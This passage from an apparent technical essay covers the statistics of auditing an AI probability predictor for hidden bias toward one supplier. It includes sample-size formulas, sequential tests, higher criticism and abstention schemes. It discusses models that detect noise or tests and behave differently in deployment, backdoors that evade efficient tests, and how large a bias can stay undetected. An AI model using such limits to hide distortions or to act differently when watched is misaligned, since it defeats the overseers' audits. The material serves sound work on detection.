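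At moderate strengths, the models still answered at least 95% of simple questions about the sentences' content correctly, so they were not choosing the disturbed sentence regardless of the question. When the researchers showed a single undisturbed sentence, no model reported a disturbance more than 12.6% of the time. At the highest strengths in the test range, most models reported dropout at least 66% of the time and Gaussian noise at least 95.9% of the time.

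One exception, Olmo3.1-32B, located disturbances well but rarely reported one in a single sentence. The researchers traced this to post-training, which made the model more likely to answer "No" to any question without a clear answer. A model's failure to report noise is therefore weak evidence that it didn't detect the noise.

If b disappears under noise, the noise may have broken a distortion, or the network may have detected unusual conditions and answered differently. Noise can also erase information about the code and push every estimate toward a default value, which changes b if A's and B's patches differ in risk. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that a model trained with dropout could have an incentive to use it as a sign of training. It could give the expected answer when dropout is present, to avoid an update to its weights, and another answer after deployment. They did not test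 whether any model does this. They asked the eight models direct questions about the noise, and according to the models' technical reports, none was trained with either kind.

Using weaker noise is only a partial solution. The highest dropout rate at which a model reported the noise no better than chance was 1.2% for Qwen3.8-27B but 36% for Seed-OSS-36B, so a tester would have to find the limit for each model. Noise too weak for a model to report may also be too weak to disrupt a distortion. The company could instead run the deployed predictor with the same noise as in the tests, so that the predictor couldn't use the noise to tell a test from real use, but this would probably make its estimates less accurate.

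## How many answers a test needs

Every test described so far can miss a real bias if the sample is too small. Before running a test, the company can calculate how many answers it needs, based on the size of the bias it wants to find and the spread of the errors.

### The basic formula

Suppose the company checks n patches, half from A and half from B, so half of the direction labels are −1 and half are +1. Let σ be the standard deviation of the errors among patches with the same label. Each group has n/2 patches, so the variance of its mean error is 2σ²/n, and the variance of the difference between the two means is 4σ²/n. Since b is half that difference, its variance is σ²/n and its standard error is σ/√n.

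A two-sided test at the 5% level rejects b = 0 when the estimate is more than z_α = 1.96 standard errors from zero. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true bias has to lie another z_β = 0.84 standard errors beyond that limit, because a normally distributed estimate falls further than that below the true value only 20% of the time. The true b must therefore be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, which gives

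n = (z_α + z_β)² × σ² / b²

The first factor is 2.80² = 7.84. For 90% power, z_β is 1.28 and the factor rises to 10.5.

If the company has exact posteriors and the errors have a spread of σ = 0.05, detecting a bias of 0.01 takes 7.84 × 0.0025 / 0.0001 = 196 answers. With resolved outcomes, which have a spread of 0.40 when 20% of the patches are faulty, detecting the same bias takes 12,544 answers, because the spread is eight times as large and the number of answers grows with the square of the spread.

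| Bias to detect | Answers with exact posteriors (σ = 0.05) | Answers with resolved outcomes (σ = 0.40) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 49 | 3,136 |
| 0.01 | 196 | 12,544 |
| 0.005 | 784 | 50,176 |
| 0.001 | 19,600 | 1,254,400 |

Tests of accuracy can need far fewer outcomes than tests of bias, although halving the difference to be detected still quadruples the number needed. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, calculate that it takes 348 resolved predictions to show that a forecaster's Brier score is 0.02 better than the market's, and 1,392 to show that it is 0.01 better. Both forecasts are scored on the same outcome, so subtracting one score from the other cancels most of the outcome's noise. A benchmark with a few hundred questions may therefore be large enough to rank forecasters but much too small to detect a bias of 0.01.

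The formula assumes equal numbers of both labels. If only 10% of the patches come from A, the company needs 2.8 times as many answers. Questions with a label of 0 don't count, so if only one question in fifty affects the named outcome, the company has to collect 9,800 questions to get 196 that count.

### Getting more from each answer

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) uses the same formula to plan comparisons between language models, and recommends analysing the difference on each question instead of comparing two averages. In the eight matched pairs from the section on statistical tests, the errors have a standard deviation of about 0.04 within each supplier, so an unpaired test for a bias of 0.01 would need about 123 answers. The differences within pairs also have a standard deviation of 0.04, but each difference contains the bias twice, so a paired test needs only 32 pairs (64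 answers). Because eight pairs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, the company should plan for more than 32.

Asking about each patch several times also reduces the number of patches needed. Suppose the error variance of 0.0025 consists of 0.0009 between patches and 0.0016 between repeated answers about the same patch. Averaging four answers per patch reduces the total to 0.0013, so the company needs 102 patches instead of 196. With unlimited answers per patch, it would still need 71. Repetition is worthwhile when the exact posterior takes a lot of computation, but it hardly helps when the test uses resolved outcomes, because almost all the noise then comes from the outcomes.

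Miller advises against removing the variation between answers by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a language model chooses its words, because this changes the behaviour under test. It can also turn variation that repeating the questions would average out into variation between questions, which repeating them cannot reduce.

A test that changes the stakes doesn't need a reference probability. With the same variation of 0.0016 between answers, it would need about 63 patches to detect an outcome-directed part of 0.01. Asking about each patch once under each release rule makes 126 answers. This assumes the wording of the rules affects every patch equally. If it doesn't, the company needs more patches.

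### Many outcomes and related questions

A company that doesn't know which outcome to test has to allow for the number of candidates. With 1,000 candidate outcomes, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance level from 5% to 0.005%. This raises z_α from 1.96 to 4.06 and the first factor from 7.84 to 24.0, so the test needs about three times as many answers. The number of answers rises slowly after that, and a million candidates would need only five times as many as a single candidate. A permutation test also needs more shuffles, at least about 20,000, to reach a p-value of 0.005%.

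*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers Holm's procedure as an alternative to Bonferroni. The procedure compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/1,000, the next smallest with 0.05/999, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. It gives the same protection against false positives as Bonferroni and detects at least as many biases, but the gain is small unless many of the outcomes show a bias.

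Related questions are more costly. If a cluster contains m questions and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the required number of answers grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

For clusters of 20 questions with a correlation of 0.2, this is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8.

| Correction | Factor | Answers with exact posteriors | Answers with resolved outcomes |
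|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 196 | 12,544 |
| 1,000 candidate outcomes | 3.1 | 600 | 38,400 |
| Clusters of 20, correlation 0.2 | 4.8 | 941 | 60,200 |
| Both | 14.7 | 2,880 | 184,000 |

Even a weak correlation within clusters matters when the clusters are large. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how accumulated messages affect language models' judgments, collected 8,387 bias scores on 63 items, about 133 per item. The correlation within items was only 0.066, but the sample was equivalent to only about 870 independent scores. Miller examined the effect of clustering on three benchmarks. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, accounting for clustering tripled the standard error. A test on such questions would need about nine times as many questions as the basic formula gives.

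The design effect of 4.8 applies when every question in a cluster has the same label, as when each project uses only one supplier. If each project has ten patches from A and ten from B, an error shared by the whole project shifts both averages equally and cancels out of their difference. The correlation then makes the comparison more precise, and 157 answers are enough instead of 941. This works only if the bias is about the same in every project.

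With few clusters, the formula is too optimistic. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with 12 clusters and estimates its power by simulation instead. The researchers added an effect of known size to simulated data, ran the planned test, and repeated this 1,000 times to see how often the test found the effect. Some effects were not detectable at any size in the simulated range.

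### Checking the results as they arrive

The formula assumes a single test after n answers, but a company that keeps using a predictor will want to check it repeatedly. If the company tests at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, an unbiased predictor has about a 19% chance of failing. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that an analyst who keeps checking indefinitely is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

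A sequential test avoids this, and e-values are one way to build one. An e-value is a non-negative number that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026) explain it in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* as the payoff from betting one unit of money against the null hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, no betting strategy makes money on average, so a large gain is evidence against the hypothesis.

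Suppose the company starts with 1 and bets 40% of its current money that each matched pair will favour A. Its money is multiplied by 1.4 if the pair favours A and by 0.6 otherwise. If the predictor is unbiased, both results are equally likely, so the expected gain is zero. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching 20 is then at most 1/20, or 5%, however often the company looks. Six of the eight pairs favoured A, so the company would have 1.4⁶ × 0.6² = 2.7, which is weak evidence. If 70% of pairs favour A in the long run, it will reach 20 after about 36 pairs on average. To watch for bias in either direction, it can use half the starting money to bet each way, which raises the average to about 45 pairs.

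*Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) studies such bets on the sizes of the errors as well as their signs. The expected number of answers again grows roughly with 1/b². For k candidate outcomes, the limit rises from 20 to 20k. With 1,000 candidates, the money has to reach 20,000, which takes about 3.3 times as many pairs as one candidate does. This is close to the factor for an ordinary test.

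Sequential tests can also find a bias that changes over time. A predictor that favours A for six months and B for the next six may have an average b of zero over the year, but the bet could reach its limit in the first half. Grob and colleagues found this kind of pattern in inflation forecasts. Some models failed mainly in periods such as the 2008 financial crisis in the United States and the post-pandemic rise in prices in the euro area, and tests on the full sample often missed these failures.

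Delayed outcomes complicate the betting. If the company makes a forecast every month and each takes twelve months to resolve, it has to place eleven more bets before it learns the result of the first. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) gives a method that splits the forecasts into twelve series, each with one forecast a year. The company then averages the highest amount each series has reached. This average has to reach about 135, instead of 20, to give the same protection against false alarms.

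The company may also use earlier results to choose which patch to examine next. Zhou and colleagues developed tests for audits that work this way, and some of the tests reached a conclusion after only 20 observations. But a sample chosen to find the worst cases cannot be used to estimate the average bias, and a predictor that passes may still fail on cases the auditor did not think to try.

### Showing that a bias is small

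If a test finds nothing significant, either the bias is small or the sample was too small to reveal it. In a study of forecasting errors, Spiro tested whether human forecasters on Metaculus moved toward language models' predictions after ChatGPT appeared, more than new evidence explained. Across 179 questions, they moved an estimated 2.3% of the distance, which was not significant. But the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7% to +7.3%, and the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the estimate. By the sample-size formula, raising that chance to 80% would have required about 1,300 questions.

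Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The company first chooses a tolerable bias, for example 0.01. It then tests two null hypotheses, that b is at least +0.01 and that b is at most −0.01. If it rejects both at the 5% level, it concludes that the bias is tolerable. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) note in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for b lies entirely between the two limits. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test is one-sided and uses 5%.

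The table shows four possible results with exact posteriors and an error spread of 0.05.

| Answers | Estimated b | 90% confidence interval | Differs significantly from 0 | Conclusion for a tolerable bias of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.005 | −0.007 to 0.017 | No | Inconclusive |
| 400 | 0.002 | −0.002 to 0.006 | No | Tolerable |
| 2,500 | 0.004 | 0.002 to 0.006 | Yes | Real but tolerable |
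| 400 | 0.015 | 0.011 to 0.019 | Yes | Too large |

An ordinary test would treat the first two results alike, although only the second is evidence that the predictor is acceptable. It would also treat the last two alike, although the bias is too large only in the last one.

If the true bias is zero, an equivalence test with 80% power needs about 214 answers with exact posteriors, slightly more than the 196 needed to detect a bias of 0.01. With resolved outcomes instead, it needs about 13,700. If the true bias is 0.005, half the tolerable size, the estimate will usually be closer to the limit, and the company needs about 620 answers with exact posteriors.

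The company has to fix the tolerable bias before it sees the results. Otherwise it could choose limits just outside the confidence interval and pass any predictor. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends basing the limits on the smallest effect that would matter. Drug regulators use preset limits of 0.80 and 1.25. They treat a generic drug as equivalent to the original if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the average drug levels the two produce in the body lies between those limits.

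### Rare, large distortions

An equivalence test, like the tests for outcome indistinguishability, can miss large errors on rare questions. If one estimate in a thousand is wrong by 0.50 in A's favour, detecting this through the average bias would take at least 78,400 answers, even with exact posteriors. Looking for the large errors directly is more efficient.

Suppose the company draws 3,000 patches at random, computes the exact posterior for each, and finds no error larger than 0.30. If the true rate of such errors is r, the chance of finding none is (1 − r)^3,000. This falls to 5% when r is about 0.1%, so the company can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact limit for n checks as 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large samples this is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the company finds one large error,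 the limit rises to about 4.7/n, or 0.16%.

Medicine uses the same rule for side effects that no trial patient has had. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, the absence of a side effect in a trial does not mean the drug cannot cause it, and regulators require the 3/n limit. The rule also applies to subgroups. If only 60 of the 3,000 patches control something critical, such as a payment system, the limit for those patches is about 5%.

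The rule assumes that a check always detects large errors. If it detects only half of them, the limit doubles to 0.2%. Resolved outcomes are unsuitable for detecting large errors because a single outcome is weak evidence of the probability. If a patch with an estimate of 0.02 proves faulty, the estimate may have been far too low, but one in fifty such patches should be faulty even if every estimate is exact.

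### Choosing a tolerable bias

The effect of a bias on decisions depends on how many estimates lie near the release threshold. Suppose the company releases patches with estimates below 0.18, and 2% of all estimates lie between 0.18 and 0.19. The density there is 0.02/0.01 = 2 per unit of probability. Lowering every estimate by 0.01 would push those patches below the threshold and change 2% of the decisions. For a small bias,

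share of decisions changed ≈ density near the threshold × size of the shift

The company can measure the density by counting past estimates, without any reference probability. If b is 0.01 in A's favour and both suppliers' estimates have a density of 2, the share of A's patches that the company releases rises by 2 percentage points and the share of B's patches falls by 2 points. Each of these decisions does the company little harm, because the patches near the threshold are only slightly riskier than the ones it would release anyway. But A gains a full sale from each extra patch released, so a bias that barely harms the company can still be valuable to A.

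The company can also start from the share of changed decisions it will accept. If that share is at most 0.5%, the tolerable bias is 0.005/2 = 0.0025. An equivalence test for an unbiased predictor then needs about 3,400 answers if they are compared with exact posteriors, or 219,000 if they are compared with resolved outcomes. The approximation fails when estimates bunch together. If every estimate were exactly 0.20, lowering them all by 0.01 would change no decisions, but lowering them by 0.03 would change every one.

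If a guardrail compares log-odds, the company should also set the tolerable bias in log-odds. Lowering an estimate from 0.51 to 0.50 changes the log-odds by 0.04, but lowering one from 0.02 to 0.01 changes them by 0.70. The sample-size formula still works if σ and b are both in log-odds. It can't be used with resolved outcomes on this scale, because they are recorded as 0 or 1, and the log-odds of both are infinite.

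The safety margin that Bengio and colleagues propose has to cover random errors as well as the bias. If estimates can be 0.01 too low on average and vary normally with a spread of 0.05, covering 95% of errors takes a margin of 0.01 + 1.64 × 0.05 = 0.092. The company would then release only patches with estimates below about 0.09. It would release fewer risky patches by mistake, but it would still treat the suppliers unequally, because the same bias would move some of A's patches across the stricter limit and keep some of B's from crossing it.

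## How much bias can stay undetected

A predictor that passes every test can still favour supplier A slightly. The amount of bias that could remain undetected depends on whether it is spread thinly across all answers or concentrated in a few.

### A small bias in every answer

Suppose the company checks 10,000 answers against exact posteriors, and the errors have a spread of 0.05. The standard error of b is then 0.0005, so by the sample-size formula the test detects a bias of 0.0014 with 80% power. It misses a bias of 0.001 about half the time and a bias of 0.0005 about 83% of the time.

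A's benefit depends on the total influence, which is the bias multiplied by N, the number of answers the company acts on. If the company audits all of them, the detectable bias is 2.8σ/√N, and the total influence at that bias is 2.8σ√N. When N grows a hundredfold, the influence that can stay undetected grows only tenfold. If the company instead audits 10,000 answers once and then relies on the result, the detectable bias stays at 0.0014 and the undetected influence can grow in proportion to N. The table converts influence into changed decisions, using the earlier density of 2 near the release threshold.

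| Answers the company acts on | Detectable bias if it audits all | Decisions changed | Detectable bias if it audits 10,000 | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0014 | 28 | 0.0014 | 28 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00014 | 280 | 0.0014 | 2,800 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.000014 | 2,800 | 0.0014 | 280,000 |

When only a fixed share of the answers is audited, the number of decisions that bias can change undetected also grows with the square root of the number of answers. Auditing 1% of the answers makes this limit ten times as high as auditing all of them, so with 100 million answers, bias could change about 28,000 decisions undetected.

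### The square-root law of covert communication

A similar rule holds for hidden radio messages. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, consider a sender, Alice, who transmits to Bob over a noisy channel while a warden, Willie, listens and tries to decide whether he is hearing only noise. They proved that if Alice and Bob share a secret codebook in advance, she can send on the order of √n bits in n uses of the channel while Willie does hardly better than guessing. If she tries to send more than that, then as n grows, either Willie will almost certainly notice or Bob will be unable to read the message reliably.

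The proof measures the distance V between the distribution of noise plus signal and the distribution of noise alone. V runs from 0 to 1, and the false-alarm and miss probabilities of the best possible test add up to 1 − V. If Alice's signal has power P and the noise has power σ², then V over n channel uses is at most (P/2σ²) × √(n/2). Alice can therefore keep V below 0.1 over 10,000 uses by holding her power to 0.28% of the noise power. Over a million uses, holding it to 0.028% is enough, so her total energy rises only tenfold for a hundred times as many uses.

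The same argument limits every possible test for a bias. If the errors are normally distributed, V is at most b√n/(2σ). For a bias of 0.0001 and 10,000 answers, this bound is 0.1, so a test with a 5% false-alarm rate detects the bias at most 15% of the time.

Willie does not know Alice's codebook, so he can only listen for extra power, whereas a tester who has named the right outcome knows which way each error should lean. A tester who has not named it is limited like Willie, because the shifts look like slightly larger random errors. With 10,000 answers, the shift must reach about 0.01 before the larger spread is detectable, which is seven times the 0.0014 above. The smallest detectable shift falls only with the fourth root of the number of answers, N, so the total undetected influence on an unnamed outcome can grow as N^(3/4) even under a full audit. Testing 1,000 candidate outcomes raises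 the detectable bias only from 0.0014 to about 0.0025, so testing a long list is well worthwhile.

The law also holds for messages hidden in images and other files. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) gives the example of a file four times as large, which can hold a hidden message only twice as long at the same risk of detection.

A better-informed warden lowers the limit on hidden messages, but the limit still follows a square-root law. In *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information*, Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues (2026) let the warden use everything he could physically learn to subtract the public part of the signal first. The maximum length of a hidden message is then proportional to the variance of what remains. For the patches, the company subtracts the reference probability. Exact posteriors leave a spread of 0.05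 and resolved outcomes leave 0.40, so a company that relies on outcomes has to accept eight times as much undetected influence.

Ahmadi and colleagues assume that Willie knows the remaining variance exactly, but they cite earlier work in which uncertainty about the noise can let the hidden message grow in proportion to n. A biased reference causes the same problem for an auditor. If expert judgments could lean toward A by 0.001, the influence that could go undetected grows in proportion to the number of answers.

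### A large bias in a few answers

If a predictor distorts 1 answer in 10,000, a random sample of 10,000 answers has about a 37% chance (0.9999^10,000) of containing no distorted ones. Even if each distorted answer were off by 0.50, the average answer would shift by only 0.00005.

If the sample does contain distorted answers, the tester still has to tell them apart from ordinary errors. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, describe when this is possible, building on results by Yuri Ingster. They consider n scores, each of which could be an error divided by the usual spread. Under the null hypothesis, all the scores follow a standard normal distribution. Under the alternative, a small fraction of them has a mean of μ instead of zero. They write the fraction as n^(−β) and μ as √(2r ln n), so a larger β means rarer distortions and a larger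 r means bigger ones. The smallest r that any test can detect is

r = β − 1/2, if β is between 1/2 and 3/4

r = (1 − √(1 − β))², if β is between 3/4 and 1

Above this boundary, the best test's error probabilities go to zero as n grows. Below it, the false-alarm and miss probabilities of any test sum to nearly 1, which is no better than guessing.

For example, 10 distorted answers in 10,000 are a fraction of 10,000^(−0.75), so β = 0.75 and r = 0.25. This gives μ = √(0.5 × 9.21) = 2.15, or an error of about 0.11 if the usual spread is 0.05.

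| Distorted answers in 10,000 | Boundary, in units of the spread | Error size at a spread of 0.05 | Average shift over all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.35 | 0.07 | 0.00027 |
| 10 | 2.15 | 0.11 | 0.00011 |
| 3 | 2.81 | 0.14 | 0.00004 |
| 1 | 4.29 | 0.21 | 0.00002 |

The boundary describes very large samples, so these values are only rough guides for 10,000 answers, but they show how much a test of the average can miss. With that test, the company could detect 40 distorted answers only if each were wrong by about 0.35 or more.

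Higher criticism, the method in Donoho and Jin's title, can detect distortions everywhere above the boundary, even if the tester doesn't know how rare or how large they are. The name comes from the statistician John Tukey, who told of a young psychologist who found 11 significant results in 250 tests at the 5% level, when chance would produce 12.5 on average. Higher criticism compares the observed and expected numbers of significant results at many significance levels and uses the largest standardized excess.

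Suppose 40 of 10,000 errors are shifted by 0.15, three times the usual spread. The average moves by only 1.2 standard errors. But chance would put about 13 errors more than three spreads above zero, and the tester finds about 33, an excess of more than five standard deviations. Looking only at the largest error works equally well in theory when distortions are very rare (10 or fewer in 10,000), but less well when they are more common.

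This count assumes that ordinary errors follow a normal distribution, but real errors often include more extreme values. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) reviews tests that assume only that the ordinary errors are symmetric around zero. With direction labels, the company could compare the 33 large errors that favour A with the 13 or so that favour B, which gives a p-value of about 0.005. When each answer provides several numbers at once, it is unclear whether higher criticism can be adapted to reach the best possible performance, according to *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021).

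### What a small bias costs in training

Training also works against a bias, because a wrong estimate raises the loss. If the posterior is p and the estimate is off by b, the expected logarithmic loss rises by about b²/(2p(1 − p)). Lowering an estimate from 0.20 to 0.19 raises it by about 0.0003 nats, the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. The exact posterior has an expected loss of 0.500 nats, and ordinary errors with a spread of 0.05 add about 0.008, roughly 25 times as much as the bias adds.

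Halving a bias halves its influence but cuts the expected loss it adds to a quarter, so training penalizes smaller biases less relative to their influence. The bias of 0.0014 adds about 0.000006 nats. Even a large distortion adds little to the average loss if it is rare. If the predictor returns 0.02 for a patch with a posterior of 0.52, the expected loss on that patch rises by 1.35 nats, but if this happens on 1 question in 10,000, the average loss rises by only 0.00014 nats.

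Comparing losses is also an inefficient way to test for bias. With exact posteriors to compare against, detecting the loss caused by a bias of 0.01 takes about 50,000 resolved outcomes, four times as many as a test of the signed errors needs. A company that knew only what the average loss should be would need about 23 million.

Bengio and colleagues argue that the constraints that make a predictor accurate also penalize coordinated deception. They expect broad deviations to move a predictor's loss into a different range. This is reasonable for large errors on questions that training covers well. If a harmful plan requires an estimate of 0.02 where the posterior is 0.20, each such answer adds 0.30 nats to the expected loss. If 1% of the training questions are of this kind, the average loss rises by 0.003 nats, ten times the increase from shifting every estimate by 0.01.

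Predictors with the same loss can favour different suppliers, as the three in the first section do, so a low loss is evidence only that the errors are small on average. The safety bound still holds because it depends on how rare coordinated patterns are among predictors with similar loss.

### Predictors that recognize a test

Suppose a predictor favours A only on questions it does not recognize as tests. If it recognizes 90% of the test questions, the measured bias is a tenth of the real one, so detecting it takes 100 times as many answers. If it recognizes every test question, no sample is large enough to detect the bias.

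Current language models have some of the information they would need to behave differently when tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of six open models to separate test prompts from deployment prompts. The classifier scored above 0.7 for every model. This score is the chance that it ranks a random test prompt above a random deployment prompt, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

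A model can recognize a test without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five had a "compliance gap" above 1%, meaning a difference between contexts in how readily they complied with requests. This is reassuring about large changes in behaviour, but all the small biases discussed here could fit within a gap of just under 1%.

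*EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it has worked out that a simulation has no real consequences. The forum post *models may behave worse when eval aware* similarly reports that the reaction depends on what a model thinks the environment is for. The company therefore cannot assume that the real bias is at least as large as the measured one.

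One way to check whether a model recognizes a test is to count how often it mentions being tested. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares this rate between safety evaluations and ordinary use of the Beam language model. The rates were similar, except in one evaluation that tried to get around the model's safeguards. The report adds that a model's silence is not evidence that it is unaware of the test. This method cannot be used on a predictor that returns only a number, because there is no text to search.

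### Patterns that no feasible test can find

The second limit that more data cannot remove is computational. Two sources of data are computationally indistinguishable if no algorithm with a realistic running time can tell them apart noticeably better than guessing. Well-encrypted text and random digits are an example, although unlimited computation could often separate them. A predictor's errors could follow a rule and still be computationally indistinguishable from noise. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that whoever trains a model can hide a backdoor that no efficient test of its answers will find. Their result concerns deliberate tampering and does not show that ordinary training produces such patterns.

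A rule's average effect on a named outcome can be measured even if the rule is perfectly hidden. If the errors favour A by 0.01 on average, a test with 196 exact posteriors has an 80% chance of detecting the bias, however complicated the rule is. The computational limit matters when nobody has named the outcome or when the distorted answers are too few to move the average. It also matters when the right answer is infeasible to compute, which Dwork and colleagues' framework allows for.

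### Auditing real answers

Because some bias can always go undetected, the company also has to limit the damage it could do. The most useful measure is to audit a random sample of real answers, chosen after the predictor has responded. The audited questions are then no different from the others, so the predictor can't recognize them. The main weakness is again the reference, because exact posteriors are rarely available and outcomes may arrive months later, when A has already made the sales.

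A random audit can also easily miss rare distortions, which is a reason to sample high-stakes questions more heavily. Suppose the predictor answers a million questions a year, 1,000 of them about patches for payment systems, and distorts 10 of those 1,000. A random audit of 10,000 answers has about a 90% chance of missing all 10. If the company reserves 500 of its 10,000 checks for the payment patches, that chance falls to about 0.1%. To estimate the average bias from such a sample, the company has to weight each answer by the inverse of its chance of selection.

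This works only if the company knows which questions matter. A hidden goal might concern patches that nobody has marked as important. If the company uses the predictor to help decide which patches are high-stakes, distorted answers could keep the relevant ones out of the sample.

### Safety margins and coarser answers

A safety margin protects a single decision if the error is smaller than the margin. A margin of 0.0014 would cover the evenly spread bias described at the start of this section, though ordinary errors need a much larger one. No practical margin covers an estimate that is wrong by 0.50.

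Margins for single answers also do not limit the sum of many small effects. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a risk budget for the whole deployment among the answers, equally or by keeping a running total. If the budget lets the log-odds of harm rise by 2 over 50 answers whose effects add up, an equal split allows each answer a rise of 0.04. But when the chance of harm is 1%, underestimating it by 0.0014 lowers the estimated log-odds by about 0.15. If the bias affects the estimate for releasing an answer but not the one for staying silent, an undetected error of this size is nearly four times the allowance for one answer.

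Another option is to round the answers, for instance to the nearest 0.05. If the estimates are spread evenly, a shift of 0.0014 then changes only 2.8% of the answers, but it moves each of those by the full 0.05. The average shift is still 0.0014, so rounding does not reduce the total influence. It does limit how much information an answer can contain. An answer with two decimals has 101 possible values, one rounded to the nearest 0.05 has 21, and a choice between "release" and "send back" has two. This is useful if the worry is a message hidden in the digits, but even a two-valued answer is enough to favour A.

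### Abstaining when models disagree

The company could also run several models and ask an engineer whenever they disagree. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) analyses a method of this kind for a system that learns to act like a human demonstrator. The system keeps many models of the demonstrator and updates their weights by Bayes' rule. It then selects every model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all the likelier ones. For each possible action, it uses the lowest probability that any selected model assigns. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks the demonstrator to act.

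Suppose three top models give a 20%, 25% and 40% chance that an engineer would reject a patch. The system takes each action with the lowest probability that any top model gives it, so it rejects the patch with probability 0.20, accepts it with probability 0.60 and asks the engineer with the remaining probability of 0.20. A single model cannot make the system take an unusual action, because every top model has to give that action some probability.

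The main theorem limits how likely a bad event becomes when the system acts in the demonstrator's place. Let p be the event's probability over t steps if the demonstrator always acts, K the number of possible actions, and w the prior weight of the correct model. Define s = K(24/w + 12)/α³ and u = t²s/(27p). The probability that the event happens while the correct model stays among the top models is at most

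t²s / (ln u − 3 ln ln(1 + u^(1/3)))³

The correct model stays among them for the whole run with probability at least 1 − α/w. If w is one in a million and α is one in a billion, this lower bound is 99.9%.

The bound approaches zero as p does, so events that the demonstrator makes extremely unlikely stay unlikely. But the bound falls very slowly. With two actions and the values above, s is about 5 × 10^34. Even for a single step, the bound drops below 1 only when p is smaller than about e^(−360 billion), so it doesn't limit any risk that a company could estimate.

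The method did much better in a simulation. The system imitated a travel agent who chose the type of restaurant for three clients, and it considered about half a million possible models of the agent. Clients quit if the recommendations clearly failed to match their tastes. Each run had 32,768 time steps, roughly 12,000 of which called for a recommendation. The system queried the agent an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit in any of the 20 runs.

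Cohen and colleagues name two main weaknesses. The correct model has to be among the candidates, which is often unrealistic, and choosing α requires estimating that model's prior weight. Commenters on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the forum post that presented the result, discussed how often the system would have to request help. One described a case in which one wrong model after another makes predictions that differ from the correct model's, so the number of requests grows in proportion to 1/w.

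Another commenter sketched a version for predictable demonstrators in which the number of questions depends mainly on the ratio of the harmful models' total prior weight to the correct model's. A respondent accepted the sketch but expected the number to grow with the square of this ratio if demonstrators are partly random and harmful models shift probabilities only slightly. With a ratio of 100, that would mean on the order of 10,000 questions instead of 100. The respondent also saw a significant chance that the ratio is 2^100 or more, which would make both versions impractical.

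For the patch predictor, the company would have to replace the half-million models with a handful of trained networks. Networks from different developers share many of their errors, so a bias from shared data would make them agree, and the engineer would not be alerted. A bias of 0.0014 also would not stand out among ordinary differences of 0.05. Bengio and colleagues add that withholding an answer is cautious only if doing nothing is safe. If a patch closes a security hole that attackers are already using, sending it back for review leaves the hole open.
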